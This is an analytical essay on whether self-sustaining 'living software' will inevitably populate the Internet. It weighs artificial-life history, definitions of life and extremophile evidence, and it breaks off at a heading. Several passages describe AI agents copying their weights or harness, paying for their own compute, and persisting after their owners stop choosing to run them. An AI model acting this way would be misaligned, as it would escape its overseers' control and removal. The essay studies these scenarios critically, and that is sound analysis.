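# Whether living software on the Internet is inevitable: the argument from life's spread across the Earth

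## The claim and the argument behind it

Living software would be a population of programs that copies itself, obtains its own resources, evolves, and continues without anyone choosing to keep it going. Since about 1990, a number of biologists, writers on AI, and researchers in artificial life (the study of human-made systems that behave like living ones) have predicted that such software will come to inhabit the Internet, much as living things came to inhabit almost every place on Earth. Some of them have called this inevitable. The argument has no standard version. Its advocates disagree about what the first such programs would be and who would make them, and several accept only part of the argument.

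The last clause of the definition is the hardest to meet, because living software would have to keep itself going whether or not anyone wanted it, as rats and dandelions do. A popular video spreads across the world's computers because people want to watch it, and the copying ends when they lose interest. Commercial software has electricity and storage because somebody pays for them.

### Replicators, worms and agents

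A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to appear. Evolution also requires that the copies sometimes differ, that later copies inherit the differences (heritable variation), and that some differences lead to more copies than others do (selection). Suppose a program spreads from machine to machine, and an error makes one copy wait longer before each move, so it escapes notice. If its descendants inherit the delay, slow spreaders will in time outnumber fast ones without anyone planning it. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, a short history of evolution experiments on computers, remark that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any system with variation, differential reproduction and inheritance.

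The oldest candidates for living software are viruses and worms. A computer virus attaches itself to another program and runs when that program runs. A worm spreads from computer to computer by itself and needs no host program.

The newer candidates use AI models. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and such models are called open-weight models. An agent is a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The harness is the ordinary software and instructions around the model that turn it into an agent.

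An agent could therefore copy itself in two ways. A weight-carrying replicator copies both its weights and its harness to each new machine, and then doesn't need any company's servers. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Internet forum LessWrong, says this is hard for current models partly because the weight files are very large. A harness-only replicator copies just its instructions and memory, which are far smaller, and keeps calling a model that a company runs. It stops working if that company closes the agent's account.

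### How the claim developed

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, the historian of science George Dyson (1997) traces it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who published an essay of the same name in 1863. Butler later recalled asking himself why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living.

In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, between 2040 and 2090. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. The forecast included engineered cells and self-copying mining machines on the Moon, and was not specific to networks. The most immediate example was computer viruses, which already had most of the properties on the pair's list of criteria for life.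 But viruses in 1990 did not evolve naturally, because a random change almost always broke them, so the variation came from human programmers.

Farmer and Belin gave two reasons for their confidence. The first was that people would build artificial life because it would be useful, which made its emergence "unavoidable because of the economic incentives". The second was a general remark about media. They wrote that computer networks form a kind of agar, the jelly on which laboratories grow bacteria, and that wherever a medium can hold large amounts of specific information, it seems that patterns appear that spread by taking over its resources. They did not derive this claim, and they admitted at the end of the paper that they had been provocative on purpose. The remark is the most general statement of the claim in this literature, and later versions mostly add detail to it.

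By the mid-1990s, the prediction was being made about the Internet. In *Viruses Are Good for You*, an article for *Wired*, the journalist Julian Dibbell (1995) reported the ecologist Tom Ray's plan to spread a reserve for evolving programs across volunteers' computers. Dibbell argued that if people refused such a reserve, wild programs would come anyway. He called the Internet "a niche that will be filled", a niche being a way of living that an environment supports. He also quoted Chris Langton, who had helped found artificial life as a field, as saying of viruses that "We're just going to have to live with them." The broader forecast attributed to Langton, that the world's networks were becoming complex enough to support a great diversity of independently evolving programs, is Dibbell's paraphrase, and Elon University's database of early predictions about the Internet lists it as such.

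Dibbell claimed more than his evidence supported. He cited viruses that had lasted for years despite the antivirus industry, including one called Jerusalem, and virus writers whose motives were not going away. He also cited Mark Ludwig, an amateur researcher who had published code that let viruses pass successful disguises on to their offspring. From this he first concluded that a wild ecology was "not inconceivable". A few pages later, he called the population of uncaged digital organisms "inevitable" without giving new evidence.

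George Dyson went further and said this had already happened. In the 1950s, the mathematician Nils Barricelli had bred self-copying numbers inside one of the first computers, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, Dyson (2012) described returning to the building in 2005 and finding a powerful server in the basement where engineers had begun work on that machine. The server was used only to keep self-replicating code out. Dyson concluded that such code "did get loose". His story does show that replicators are common on the Internet. But he counted nearly all successful software as self-reproducing, including the products Apple sells, and most of that software spreads because people choose to install it. His claim that the world is full of replicators is therefore weaker than the claim that it contains living software.

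The biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and the communication scholar Martin Hilbert tried to measure how far things had gone. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, put the world's stored digital information in 2014 at about 5 × 10²¹ bytes. For comparison they took an estimate of all the DNA in all the cells on Earth, 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs. One byte can encode four base pairs, so this comes to 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes. Digital storage already exceeded the genomes of all living humans, taken individually, by a factor of about 500. It fell short of the whole biosphere by a factor of

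1.325 × 10³⁷ ÷ (5 × 10²¹) ≈ 2.65 × 10¹⁵,

or about 51 doublings. The three expected digital storage to close the gap in about 110 years at its current growth of 30 to 38 per cent a year. That figure holds only at the top of the range. At 38 per cent the sum gives 110 years, and at 30 per cent about 135. Either way it assumes that exponential growth continues for more than a century, and the paper itself notes that energy supply may get in the way.

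A bigger problem with the comparison is that nearly all DNA sits in organisms that reproduce, whereas digital information is mostly passive data, such as photographs, which don't become more alive as their number grows. Gillings and colleagues do argue that digital information is subject to selection, since a frequently downloaded video becomes more abundant than one people ignore, but the selecting force in that case is human attention. They therefore foresee a merger of biology and technology, perhaps a symbiosis that turns parasitic, more than a wild population of programs.

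In *Envisioning Artificial Life*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson calls it obvious that within a millennium organisms, organisations and devices will merge into artificial life, which will colonise a far wider range of niches than biology has. He agrees with the others about how far artificial life will spread, but he doesn't expect it to be wild. He expects that someone will design each creature to meet a demand, someone will pay for it, and owners and governments will keep rights over it. Much of what he describes would not count as living software under the definition above, because people would go on choosing it.

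Farmer and Belin thought hardware was the easy part. They believed computing still lacked software that could write other software and pursue goals in surroundings that nobody had fully specified. AI agents now do both, which is probably why the claim is being made so forcefully again. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, another LessWrong essay, argues that an agent that earns more than it spends can survive, an agent that can survive can replicate, and an agent that can replicate will evolve and spread into every economic niche. In its example, an engineer gives an imaginary Agent A $50 and walks away. The agent wins a $40 programming job, spends $30 on calls to a model, and keeps the remaining $10. When its balance passes $150, it starts a copy, gives it $50, and passes on what it has learned about debugging.

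The arithmetic is fine, but the essay concedes that agents could not yet support themselves in this way. The summary makes the step from surviving to replicating sound like a law of nature, but in the example Agent A makes a copy because its human creator instructed it to. Steven McCulloch, who predicts a "Rogue Agent Explosion" from similar reasoning, also starts with a person who tells an agent to make money by any means or die. He wants people to make such agents visible while there is still a chance to stop or steer them, so he does not regard the result as settled.

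*The Next Ecology* (2026) makes the most specific recent forecast, that a self-replicating digital ecology will emerge and that self-replicating weights will probably appear by the end of 2027. It argues that the strongest models need about a million dollars' worth of hardware, too much for a fugitive program, but that open-weight models have become capable enough to be dangerous and may soon be cheap enough to cover their own costs through online work or crime. A model that controlled its own server could alter its copies and see which did best, adding deliberate research to natural selection. According to the paper, this is the great difference from older viruses, which had to wait for a human programmer to improve them. The 2027 date rests on the writer's judgement and on a query to FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, which called late 2027 plausible.

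News writing now also describes AI agents in biological terms. Jack Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, described Moltbook, a discussion site where the posters are AI agents, as the first agent ecology to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) likened the spread of agents to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 500 million years ago. Developers and startups deploy the agents Axios described, so their population grows because people add to it, not because the agents reproduce.

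### The five premises

Hardly any of these writers separates the steps of the argument. Laid out in order, they are as follows.

1. **Software can be alive.** Without this, the history of living things gives no particular reason to expect anything of programs.
2. **Life comes to fill every environment that can support it.** This general rule is what turns "could happen" into "will happen".
3. **The Internet is such an environment for software.** The rule has no bearing on the Internet unless a program could find there what it needs to keep going.
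4. **A first self-sustaining program will appear.** A habitable place stays empty until something arrives, and here the arrival would be a founder, the first program from which a lasting population would descend.
5. **It will survive attempts to remove it, and it will evolve.** A founder that engineers delete within a week leaves no population behind, and one that never changes falls short of the definition.

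**Conclusion: living software on the Internet is inevitable.**

On Earth, premises 2 and 3 would almost be enough to give the conclusion. A new volcanic island has living neighbours whose seeds and spores blow in, and nobody works to keep it bare. The Internet has no neighbouring population of living software, so somebody or something has to supply the founder, and it has a large security industry. Premises 4 and 5 address these two differences.

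Advocates rely on different premises. For Farmer and Belin, the founder comes from commerce, for Dibbell from virus writers, and for McCulloch from someone reckless with an agent and a budget. This variety supports premise 4, because the founder could arise by any of several independent routes, but it doesn't support premise 5, which is assumed in most of the essays.

### Two ways to read the analogy

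The spread of life across the Earth can support premise 2 in two ways, and writers often slide between them.

One version of the argument is inductive. Life has moved into one environment after another, the Internet is a new environment, so life will move into it as well. The computer scientist David Ackley came close to this when he looked for guidance in the idea that the explosive growth of computing has antecedents in the long development of life on Earth. But all known organisms share one ancestry and one basic chemistry, so the many environments they occupy may amount to a single case. Farmer and Belin themselves called biology "parochial" for this reason. Extending the induction from carbon-based cells to computer programs is also a larger step than any it has covered before. Even for life on Earth, a handful of habitable places that it had failed to occupy would weaken the rule.

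The other reading appeals to a mechanism. If something copies itself with heritable differences and can reach unused resources, its copies will increase, and the variants that are better at getting resources will increase most. This mechanism does not depend on carbon or water. Ulrich (2026) argues along these lines in *AI and Ethics* that cloud platforms, shared open-source code and cryptocurrency incentives already supply replication, variation and differences in fitness, so software populations could gather money and influence without general intelligence. His only support is three invented scenarios, which show how this might happen but not how likely it is.

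Some objections would defeat the inductive argument but not the argument from mechanism. If biologists found a warm, wet, nutrient-rich place with nothing living in it, the inductive rule that life fills every such place would be false, but someone who relied on the mechanism could answer that no replicator had got there yet. The objection that programs are nothing like cells also fails against the mechanism, which requires only copying, inheritance and something to live on.

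The drawback of this reading is that the mechanism describes only what happens once suitable replicators exist and have resources within reach. It doesn't guarantee that a founder will appear, that any of the Internet's computing power (nearly all of which has an owner) will be available to it, or that altered copies of a program will still run. Anyone who takes this reading has to establish premises 3, 4 and 5 from facts about computers and the people who run them, with little help from the history of life. Even the step from selection to lasting evolution is uncertain. Taylor and colleagues report that many digital evolution systems produce an early burst of novelty and then settle into a near-steady state, which suggests to them that variation, inheritance and differential reproduction are not enough by themselves to sustain evolution.

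## When software would count as alive

The inductive argument applies to software only if software can count as alive. The argument from mechanism doesn't depend on the word "alive", but it does depend on which properties let rats and bacteria persist unaided, and whether a program could have them. Biologists have no agreed definition of life. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports that Edward Trifonov compared 123 definitions, many of which conflict, and reduced them to "self-reproduction with variations". Some software already meets that minimum. The better-known definitions include further requirements, which vary from one definition to another.

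### The NASA formula

The definition of life that astrobiologists quote most often is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". It came out of discussions around 1992 in a twelve-member panel advising NASA on research into life beyond the Earth, and it became known through a book foreword by a panel member, the biochemist Gerald Joyce. Joyce told Mullen (2013), in *Forming a Definition for Life*, that nobody voted on the wording and that NASA does not use it to decide which research to fund.

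The word "chemical" excludes every program, but the panel kept it because NASA did not expect to find computers on Mars or Titan. Its members had discussed whether life could consist of bits, and they wanted to encourage research on life in computers where it helped explain chemical life. The exclusion therefore reflects what NASA was looking for, and is no reason to think that a non-chemical system with all the other properties would lack anything important. Irene Chen, a systems biologist at Harvard, said in Wired's *Could Life Evolve On The Internet?* (2008) that people can already make things in a computer that meet NASA's criteria, except that they are not chemical. Her example was Avida, a computer world in which self-copying programs mutate and compete.

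Whether Chen was right depends on what "self-sustaining" means, and accounts differ on what the panel intended. On Joyce's reading, all the information a system needs in order to evolve must be inside the system and must itself be able to evolve. A biological virus does not qualify on its own, because its genes evolve only with the help of a host cell's machinery, but the virus and the cell together do. RNA that copies and mutates in a test tube with the help of protein enzymes does not qualify either, because those enzymes evolved elsewhere and cannot evolve in the tube. Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, reports a looser reading, in which living things may eat but must not depend on an intelligent being, "a gardener or a keeper", to provide for them.

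Avida's programs don't count as alive on Benner's reading, because a researcher provides the computer. It is less clear whether they count on Joyce's reading. The rules by which they copy themselves are part of a computer world that people wrote and that does not evolve. A critic can object that this world controls the programs as a puppeteer would, but a defender can reply that it serves as their physics, and no organism evolves its own physics.

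The panel applied the word "capable" to populations, because a mule or a dying animal cannot evolve, and chose it so that explorers would not have to observe a population evolving. But Joyce's laboratory had made RNA molecules that evolved using only information within the system, and he hesitated to call them alive because they had not evolved any new functions. *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the “NASA Definition” of Life* (Cowing, 2026) reports a proposal to replace "capable of" with "demonstrating". Under that wording, a program's design would not be enough to call it alive, because somebody would have to show a population of it evolving.

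For AI agents, the word "Darwinian" may be the most troublesome part of the formula. Benner points out that if parents began to design their children's genes, humans would no longer count as life, because their improvements would no longer come from unplanned mutations. He takes this as a reason to look for a better definition. An agent that studied its failures and rewrote its copies accordingly would be excluded for the same reason, and Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve in this partly deliberate way. A definition that excluded such an agent would be of little use to anyone worried about its spread.

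### Lists of properties, and the case of the computer virus

Farmer and Belin doubted that any single property marks off living things, so they listed eight that they associated with life:

- It is a pattern in space and time, not a particular piece of matter. Most of a person's cells are replaceable.
- It reproduces itself, or has relatives that do. (Mules are alive but sterile.)
- It stores a description of itself, as organisms do in DNA.
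- It has a metabolism, which turns matter and energy from outside into its own pattern and activity.
- It interacts with its environment, responding to changes or anticipating them.
- Its parts depend on one another, which is why it can die.
- It is stable under small disturbances.
- Its lineage can evolve.

They left growth off the list because crystals, clouds and rubbish dumps grow too. They preferred to treat life as a matter of degree. They judged that computer viruses had every property on the list except possibly the last two.

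In 1994 the computer security researcher Eugene Spafford judged computer viruses against the same list, with growth added, but much more strictly. He agreed that they store a description of themselves, respond to their surroundings and have parts that depend on one another, and that they grow, since the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. But he questioned whether they reproduce, because the computer does the copying and the virus only supplies instructions. If that counted as reproduction, he argued, the blueprints for a photocopier would reproduce too. He denied that they have a metabolism, because a computer of the time drew the same power whether it was running a virus, a game or nothing. He also denied that they evolve. Some viruses had more than a dozen variants, but programmers had written them. The nearest thing to an exception was a pair of Macintosh virus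 strains that sometimes combined into a new form, which was usually sterile. Spafford concluded that computer viruses were not alive and that no refinement could make them so without drastically changing what "life" means.

His objection about reproduction would also count against biological viruses, because the host cell copies them. In *Real artificial life*, Ackley (2000) answers the objection about metabolism by arguing that the processor spends energy on a program while running it, and that this is what matters, even if the processor would otherwise have spent the same amount on something else. Modern processors also draw less power when idle. The objection about evolution is much stronger, and it matches what Farmer and Belin had found.

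Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, reach the opposite verdict, that computer viruses are at least as alive as biological ones, though they wrongly cite Spafford as agreeing. On their view, an incomplete system is alive if it can turn another system into an organism that serves the first system's reproduction, as a biological virus does to a cell and a computer virus does to a computer. They mention Simile and Zmist, two computer viruses that rewrite their own code, as evidence of variation. Spafford had already considered viruses that disguise their copies, and replied that the disguises follow a pattern some programmer devised and leave the virus's function unchanged.

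Stephen Hawking called a computer virus a form of life (Watts, 1994, *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*). In 2008 Martin Nowak, a Harvard researcher who works on the mathematics of evolution, told Wired that "Computer viruses are some form of evolution." That is true if the process includes the programmers who write new variants and the antivirus companies that remove them, but in that sense car models evolve too. Nowak did not say that the viruses were alive, and he was more interested in the new kinds of social life that the Internet had given people.

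Arguments like these are hard to settle with a list of life's properties. Rennard (2004) explains in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* that a list drawn from the one known example of life cannot show which properties are essential or why they occur together.

### Ray's test and self-production

Tom Ray tried to do without a list. In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a system counts as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, by which he means that it can evolve structures or processes its creator neither built in nor foresaw. Worms and computer viruses fail, since they copy themselves but do not evolve, and Ray thought it unlikely that they ever would. He thought that the programs in his own system, Tierra, passed. (They copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer.)

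Ray insisted on self-replication for a practical reason. If an outside program does the copying, it also sets the criterion for success, and nothing in the population can evolve a new way of living. Bus companies, for instance, can improve timetables by mutation and selection, but an outside program makes all the copies, so a timetable could never evolve to live off other timetables.

"Open-ended" is harder to apply. Stepney describes a strict version, in which a system must keep producing things that do not fit its existing description. Many simulations could never do this, because their fixed code determines in advance everything that can happen. Joyce told Mullen that even life on Earth is not open-ended, since a big enough asteroid would end it. A lasting population on the Internet would only have to evolve enough to cope with the changes that people make to computers and their defences.

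The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started from a different idea, that living things make themselves, which they called autopoiesis. *Computer Based Life* (Dorin, 1996) gives their full definition. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, the components must continually regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the machine a distinct unit in the space where they exist, by fixing the extent of the network. A cell fits the definition because its enzymes build more enzymes and a membrane that holds them together. A clock doesn't fit, because it makes no clock parts, and a sorting program doesn't either, because it produces a sorted list and not more of the program. The definition doesn't require reproduction or evolution, so a sterile animal such as a mule fits it.

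Almost no existing software would count as alive. Dorin argues that no software could, because Maturana and Varela required autopoiesis in physical space, and logic, not physical contact, connects the parts of a program. A program remains the same program even if it is moved to different memory locations. In his view, the computer might conceivably be alive, but the program could not be. The difficulty with this argument is that Maturana and Varela illustrated their own idea with a computer model, which later researchers got to work, as Stepney recounts.

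The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a related argument. He held that each component of an organism is there because another component made it, whereas the components of a machine are there because someone outside the machine built it. He counted running software as a machine. Stepney reports that researchers who have followed up this argument still disagree about it, and then assumes that life in a computer is possible.

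AI has made Rosen's contrast less sharp. Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that language models already write code and training data for building and running language models. If an agent repaired its own harness, rented new servers and replaced lost copies, many of its parts would be there because of something it had done, though its chips would still come from a factory. Stepney requires a living system to produce itself, pursue goals it sets for itself, and adapt in an open-ended way. No program yet meets all three requirements, though Stepney allows that some may be partially alive.

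### Simulated storms and real viruses

In a 1986 passage quoted by Rennard, Chris Langton hoped to build models so lifelike that they would stop being models of life and become examples of it. Strong artificial life is the view that this is possible, while weak artificial life is the view that a program can only model living things, as a forecasting program models the weather.

At a workshop on the subject, the physicist Steen Rasmussen argued for the strong view. He reasoned that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and there are criteria for telling living things from non-living ones, so there can be life in a computer. The weak point is the step from simulating a process to producing the real thing. Critics say a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. Defenders answer that it would wet a simulated person, or that life differs from a storm because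 its essence is organisation, which a computer can reproduce exactly. Rennard thinks neither side can refute the other, and calls the belief that physical processes are computations a matter of faith.

Ackley avoids the dispute by pointing out that a running program is physical. It takes up a particular stretch of memory where nothing else can be, and gives off heat that a cooling system has to remove. Whatever one thinks of a simulated forest fire, a computer virus is not a model of something else, and is as real as the files it infects. In 1999 the Melissa virus was reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks, and it clogged networks and disabled servers around the world.

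This answers the hurricane objection for programs on the Internet. It doesn't show that Melissa was alive, since a falling rock is real too. The remaining question is whether real programs can have the right properties, which is partly a question of engineering. Premise 1 therefore doesn't depend on the most disputed part of strong artificial life. Tierra's programs can act only on a simulated computer, and Ray himself says that they are only data to the real machine. So someone could hold that they merely model life and still agree that a worm that evolved on real computers would be alive.

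### Four conditions

The definitions conflict partly because "alive" combines the four conditions that define living software, and a program can meet some without meeting the others. The conditions are that it copies itself, obtains its own resources (energy, material or computing), evolves, and continues without anyone choosing to keep it going.

Biologists have noticed parts of this separation. *The essence of life* criticises the NASA definition for combining self-sustainment, which is a property of individuals, with evolution, which is a property of lineages. Korthof (2006), in *Similarities and Dissimilarities of Computer Viruses and Biological Viruses*, reproduces a diagram that shows evolving things and living things as two overlapping groups. The diagram places both computer and biological viruses outside the living group because it follows the chemist Tibor Gánti's definition of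 life, which requires a metabolism and a membrane as well as stored information.

| | Copies itself | Obtains its own resources | Evolves | Continues without anyone's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | In a weak sense: a fragment can seed a new crystal | Passively, from the surrounding solution | No | Yes |
| Biological virus | Yes, inside a host cell | Yes, by taking over the cell | Yes | Yes |
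| 1980s computer virus | Yes, when someone runs an infected program or starts a computer from an infected disk | Yes, by using the host computer's processor and storage | No: programmers write the variants | Yes, as long as people unknowingly pass it on |
| Tierra program | Yes | Partly: it competes for processor time and memory that a researcher supplies | Yes | No: it ends when the researcher stops the run |
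| AI agent that pays for its own computing | Not necessarily | Yes, by buying them | Only if its copies differ in ways that later copies inherit | Only if it would carry on after its owner lost interest |

Only the biological virus meets all four conditions, and Joyce and Dorin both decline to call it alive, so the conditions are easier to satisfy than some definitions of life. They are still demanding enough for the question of whether software could become a permanent inhabitant of the Internet, because something can persist without meeting a stricter definition, as smallpox did for centuries.

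Each kind of software in the table lacks something that another kind has. The computer virus spreads without permission but doesn't evolve, while the Tierra program evolves but runs only as long as a researcher lets it. Under the definitions, one program could do both. The obstacles are practical, mainly that ordinary code breaks easily. Ray also confined his evolving programs to a simulated computer, partly because escaped ones might be hard to eradicate.

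An AI agent that copies its weight file makes a perfect copy, and Hintze points out that perfect copying rules out evolution, although the agent's instructions and memory could still vary from copy to copy. Hintze therefore built very small language models that reproduce in another way. Each model writes out a 1,791-byte text, which a computer runs as a program to train a new model. The new model learns to write out the same text, and mistakes in the writing serve as mutations.

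Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of each model's 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. Hintze then added to the text some comments, which the computer copies but does not execute. One mutant with a harmless change in the comments passed it on to all 20 of its offspring. In further experiments, selection improved such models but also favoured more accurate copying, which could eventually stop their evolution. Language models can therefore copy themselves and evolve in principle, but these did so inside a sealed environment that trained each new generation for them. Hintze finds that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

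In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) distinguishes organisms, which primarily work to maintain themselves by taking energy from their surroundings, from machines, which pursue goals that people assign to them. Intelligence does not remove this difference, since bacteria and slime moulds maintained themselves long before anything had a brain. Hossaini considers computer viruses a borderline case and thinks they could become dangerously unpredictable if they began to mutate spontaneously.

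The distinction fits most present-day agents well. An agent told to book a flight has nothing left to do once it has booked one. But the distinction is less clear when the assigned goal is to keep running. Suppose the creator of Agent A, the imaginary agent that earns money and starts copies of itself, dies and the agent keeps running. Nobody is assigning the goal any longer, and if the copies differ, those whose instructions best keep them running will leave the most descendants. Selection would then maintain the goal, as it does in organisms.

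Hossaini's energy requirement is harder for software to meet because a program has no body with which to gather energy. But it can pay a hosting bill, much as most people in cities pay for their electricity and food. Hossaini also proposes searching the Internet for unexplained flows of energy and information, because no one knows whether self-maintaining agents already live there. This uncertainty is not evidence that they do.

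### Dependence on people

Software runs on chips that people make, in buildings they cool, with power they generate. If all of this stopped, every program would stop too. So it seems that no population of programs could be self-sustaining, however well it copied itself and evolved.

Hintze replies that no organism meets such a standard. Humans need amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and a virus relies entirely on its host's metabolism. Obligate parasites, which cannot complete their life cycle without a host, are a better example than viruses because nobody doubts that they are alive. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. Gut bacteria get their food and warmth from their host, and Koh and Ling use one of them, *Escherichia coli*, as their plainest example of a living thing.

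Software could count as alive even if it depends on artificial resources that humans provide. Rats live on grain that farmers grow and store for other purposes. Similarly, a power company can keep a program running without knowing that the program exists.

The reply fails once somebody has to choose to provide for the software in particular. People feed their gut bacteria without deciding to, but a cloud company can decide whether to keep an account open, and, as Ackley observes, every piece of computing hardware has an owner. An agent whose account survives because nobody has noticed it is like the rat. If the company knows what the agent is and keeps it because it pays its bills, the agent is closer to livestock. Livestock are alive, so Benner's test of whether a creature needs a keeper is a better test of wildness than of life, but living software in the sense that matters here has to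 be wild.

Harness-only replicators face a separate problem under Joyce's test, because most of their abilities come from weights that a company trained and that do not evolve with them. They resemble the RNA in the test tube, which relies on enzymes from elsewhere. A weight-carrying replicator comes closer to passing because it takes the information in the weights with it, although the knowledge of how to make chips stays with people. One could widen the system to include those people, as Joyce allows a virus and its host cell to pass together. But the living system would then be human society and its software, and human society already contains life.

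Computers also differ from the hosts of parasites. Hosts renew a parasite's habitat by breeding, but computers exist only because people keep buying them. Their owners can wipe them, alter them or replace them with designs that won't run a given program, whereas a tapeworm's host cannot redesign its own gut. The comparison with parasites therefore supports the claim that dependent software could be alive, but gives little reason to think it would survive a determined effort by owners to remove it.

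## How completely life has colonised the Earth

Premise 2 is that life comes to fill every environment that can support it. Biologists have spent decades looking for life in scalding vents, ice and strong acid, and have usually found it. Merino, Aronson and colleagues (2019) write in *Living at the Extremes* that microbes have evolved to occupy "virtually all available environmental niches".

Whether a place is "available" or "can support" life has to be judged by something other than whether anything lives there. Otherwise, the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything about the Internet. To test whether an empty place is habitable, researchers can compare its conditions with those that organisms tolerate in the laboratory, or put organisms there and see whether they survive.

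### The measured limits

Most of the hardiest organisms are bacteria or archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life). The table shows the most extreme conditions in which researchers have seen a microbe grow. Each one-point drop in pH means a tenfold increase in acidity, and stomach acid has a pH of roughly 1.5. Water activity measures how much of the water in a substance is free for organisms to use. Pure water has a value of 1, and water saturated with table salt about 0.755.

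| Condition | Most extreme growth observed | Organism and its source | Extremes at the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | −15 °C | A bacterium from sea ice | −98.6 °C, in East Antarctica |
| Heat | 122 °C | An archaeon from a deep-sea vent | Above 450 °C, at deep-sea vents |
| Acidity | pH −0.06 | An archaeon from a Japanese hot spring | pH −3.6, in drainage from a Californian mine |
| Alkalinity | pH 12.5 | A bacterium from a Californian spring | pH 13.3, in a polluted Polish lake |
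| Pressure | 125 megapascals | An archaeon from a deep-sea vent | 112 megapascals, in ocean trenches |
| Dryness | Water activity 0.585 | A fungus from a wooden ornament | About 0.23, in an Ethiopian pond |

Pressure is the only condition for which life's recorded tolerance exceeds anything found at the Earth's surface. The other limits partly reflect chemistry. Merino and colleagues put the theoretical temperature limits for life at about −40 and 150 °C. Above 150 °C the large molecules in cells fall apart, and at −40 °C a cell would need around 100 million years to replace its own carbon.

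*Wooden owl that redefines Earth's biosphere* (Hallsworth, 2019) describes his group's nearly twenty-year effort to beat the dryness record, a water activity of 0.605 set in 1968 by a fungus from a prune. They succeeded with a fungus from a pair of wooden owls that he had bought at a Paris street market. At a water activity of 0.585, its spores took 11 days to start germinating and 57 to produce divided cells. Merino and colleagues also accept a report of active microbes at about 0.4, in a brine lake on the Mediterranean sea floor. Hallsworth objects that nobody has independently confirmed it and that the data do not show living cells.

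Several of these records have been extended over the years, so a place with no known life may only look uninhabitable because nobody has found an organism that can live there. Merino and colleagues included Antarctica's Don Juan Pond, which is full of calcium chloride, among the places where they knew of no demonstrated life. In 2026, *Mechanisms of unique chaotropic resistance and biocalcification in a halophilic Virgibacillus* described a bacterium from microbial mats at the pond, although the mats are a different habitat from the brine.

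The limits also differ between kinds of organism. Bains (2026), in *The Maximum Growth Temperature for Eukaryotes Is Thermodynamically Driven but Ecologically Contingent*, reports that no eukaryote (an organism whose cells have a nucleus, such as an animal, plant or fungus) is known to complete its life cycle above 65 °C, but hotter springs are full of microbes. Premise 2 can therefore mean only that something will live in a habitable place, not that any particular kind of organism will.

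### Dallol

The best-studied candidate for a lifeless place with liquid water is Dallol, a salt dome above a magma chamber in Ethiopia's Danakil desert. Hot brine rises through the salt and collects in pools that are about ten times as salty as the sea, have a pH of about 0 or lower, and reach 108 °C where the brine comes out.

Microbes can cope with extreme heat, acid or salt, but none were known to be adapted to all three at once, according to *Hyperdiverse archaea near life limits at the polyextreme geothermal Dallol area* (Belilla, Moreira and colleagues, 2019). The team took samples across the area, tried to grow microbes from them, and looked for cells and DNA. They found a great variety of archaea in the salt plain beside the dome and in a nearby salt lake, but the pools on the dome and two magnesium-rich lakes seemed to hold no life. The team's own account, *Archaea, biomorphs and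 life limits at the geothermal field of Dallol*, concludes that some places on the Earth's surface are sterile even though they have liquid water.

Another team had reported the opposite the same year. *Ultra-small microorganisms in the polyextreme conditions of the Dallol volcano, Northern Afar* described tiny structures in the mineral deposits of the hot springs and identified them as archaea. A later paper, *Methanogenesis at High Temperature, High Ionic Strength and Low pH*, claimed that microbes were making methane there.

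Belilla, Iniesto and colleagues (2022) tried to explain these findings in *Active Microbial Airborne Dispersal and Biomorphs as Confounding Factors for Life Detection*. They left six small filters on the dome for five days, and the wind covered them with bacteria, fungi, algae and a few archaea. Some of the archaea were close relatives of the one the rival team had found, which could therefore easily have blown in from the salt plain. The fluorescent dyes that both rival papers used to reveal cells also stuck to mineral grains. The researchers who reported the methane had not measured how much was in their samples at the start.

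In the 2022 study, Belilla and colleagues also tested directly whether the pools were habitable by exposing several kinds of microbe to brine from one of them. These included a salt-loving archaeon and a natural community from the salt plain. Most of the DNA disappeared within two minutes, and none was detectable after five. The brine had cooled to about 32 °C, so heat was not the cause.

A Belgian team reached a similar conclusion from ten bodies of water in the area. Moors, De Craen and colleagues (2023), in *The waterbodies of the halo-volcanic Dallol complex*, found no life in pools that were both saturated with salt and extremely acidic. Their measurements suggest that acidity helps to explain this. The dome's pools had a water activity of about 0.73, almost the same as the nearby salt lake, where archaea flourish, but their pH was about −0.5, compared with 5.4 in the lake.

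Some microbes can tolerate the salt alone, and others live in acid nearly this strong. *Life resists chemistry not conditions* (Kish, 2026) discusses the suggestion that adaptations to salt and acid conflict. Many salt-loving archaea survive by keeping large amounts of potassium inside their cells. This requires close control over what crosses the cell membrane, which strong acid can disrupt.

The Dallol pools show that life does not colonise every place that has water. Cells fall into the pools continually, many from salt-adapted populations nearby, but none seems to have founded a lineage that can live there. This is consistent with premise 2, because organisms that land in the pools die.

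### The driest soils

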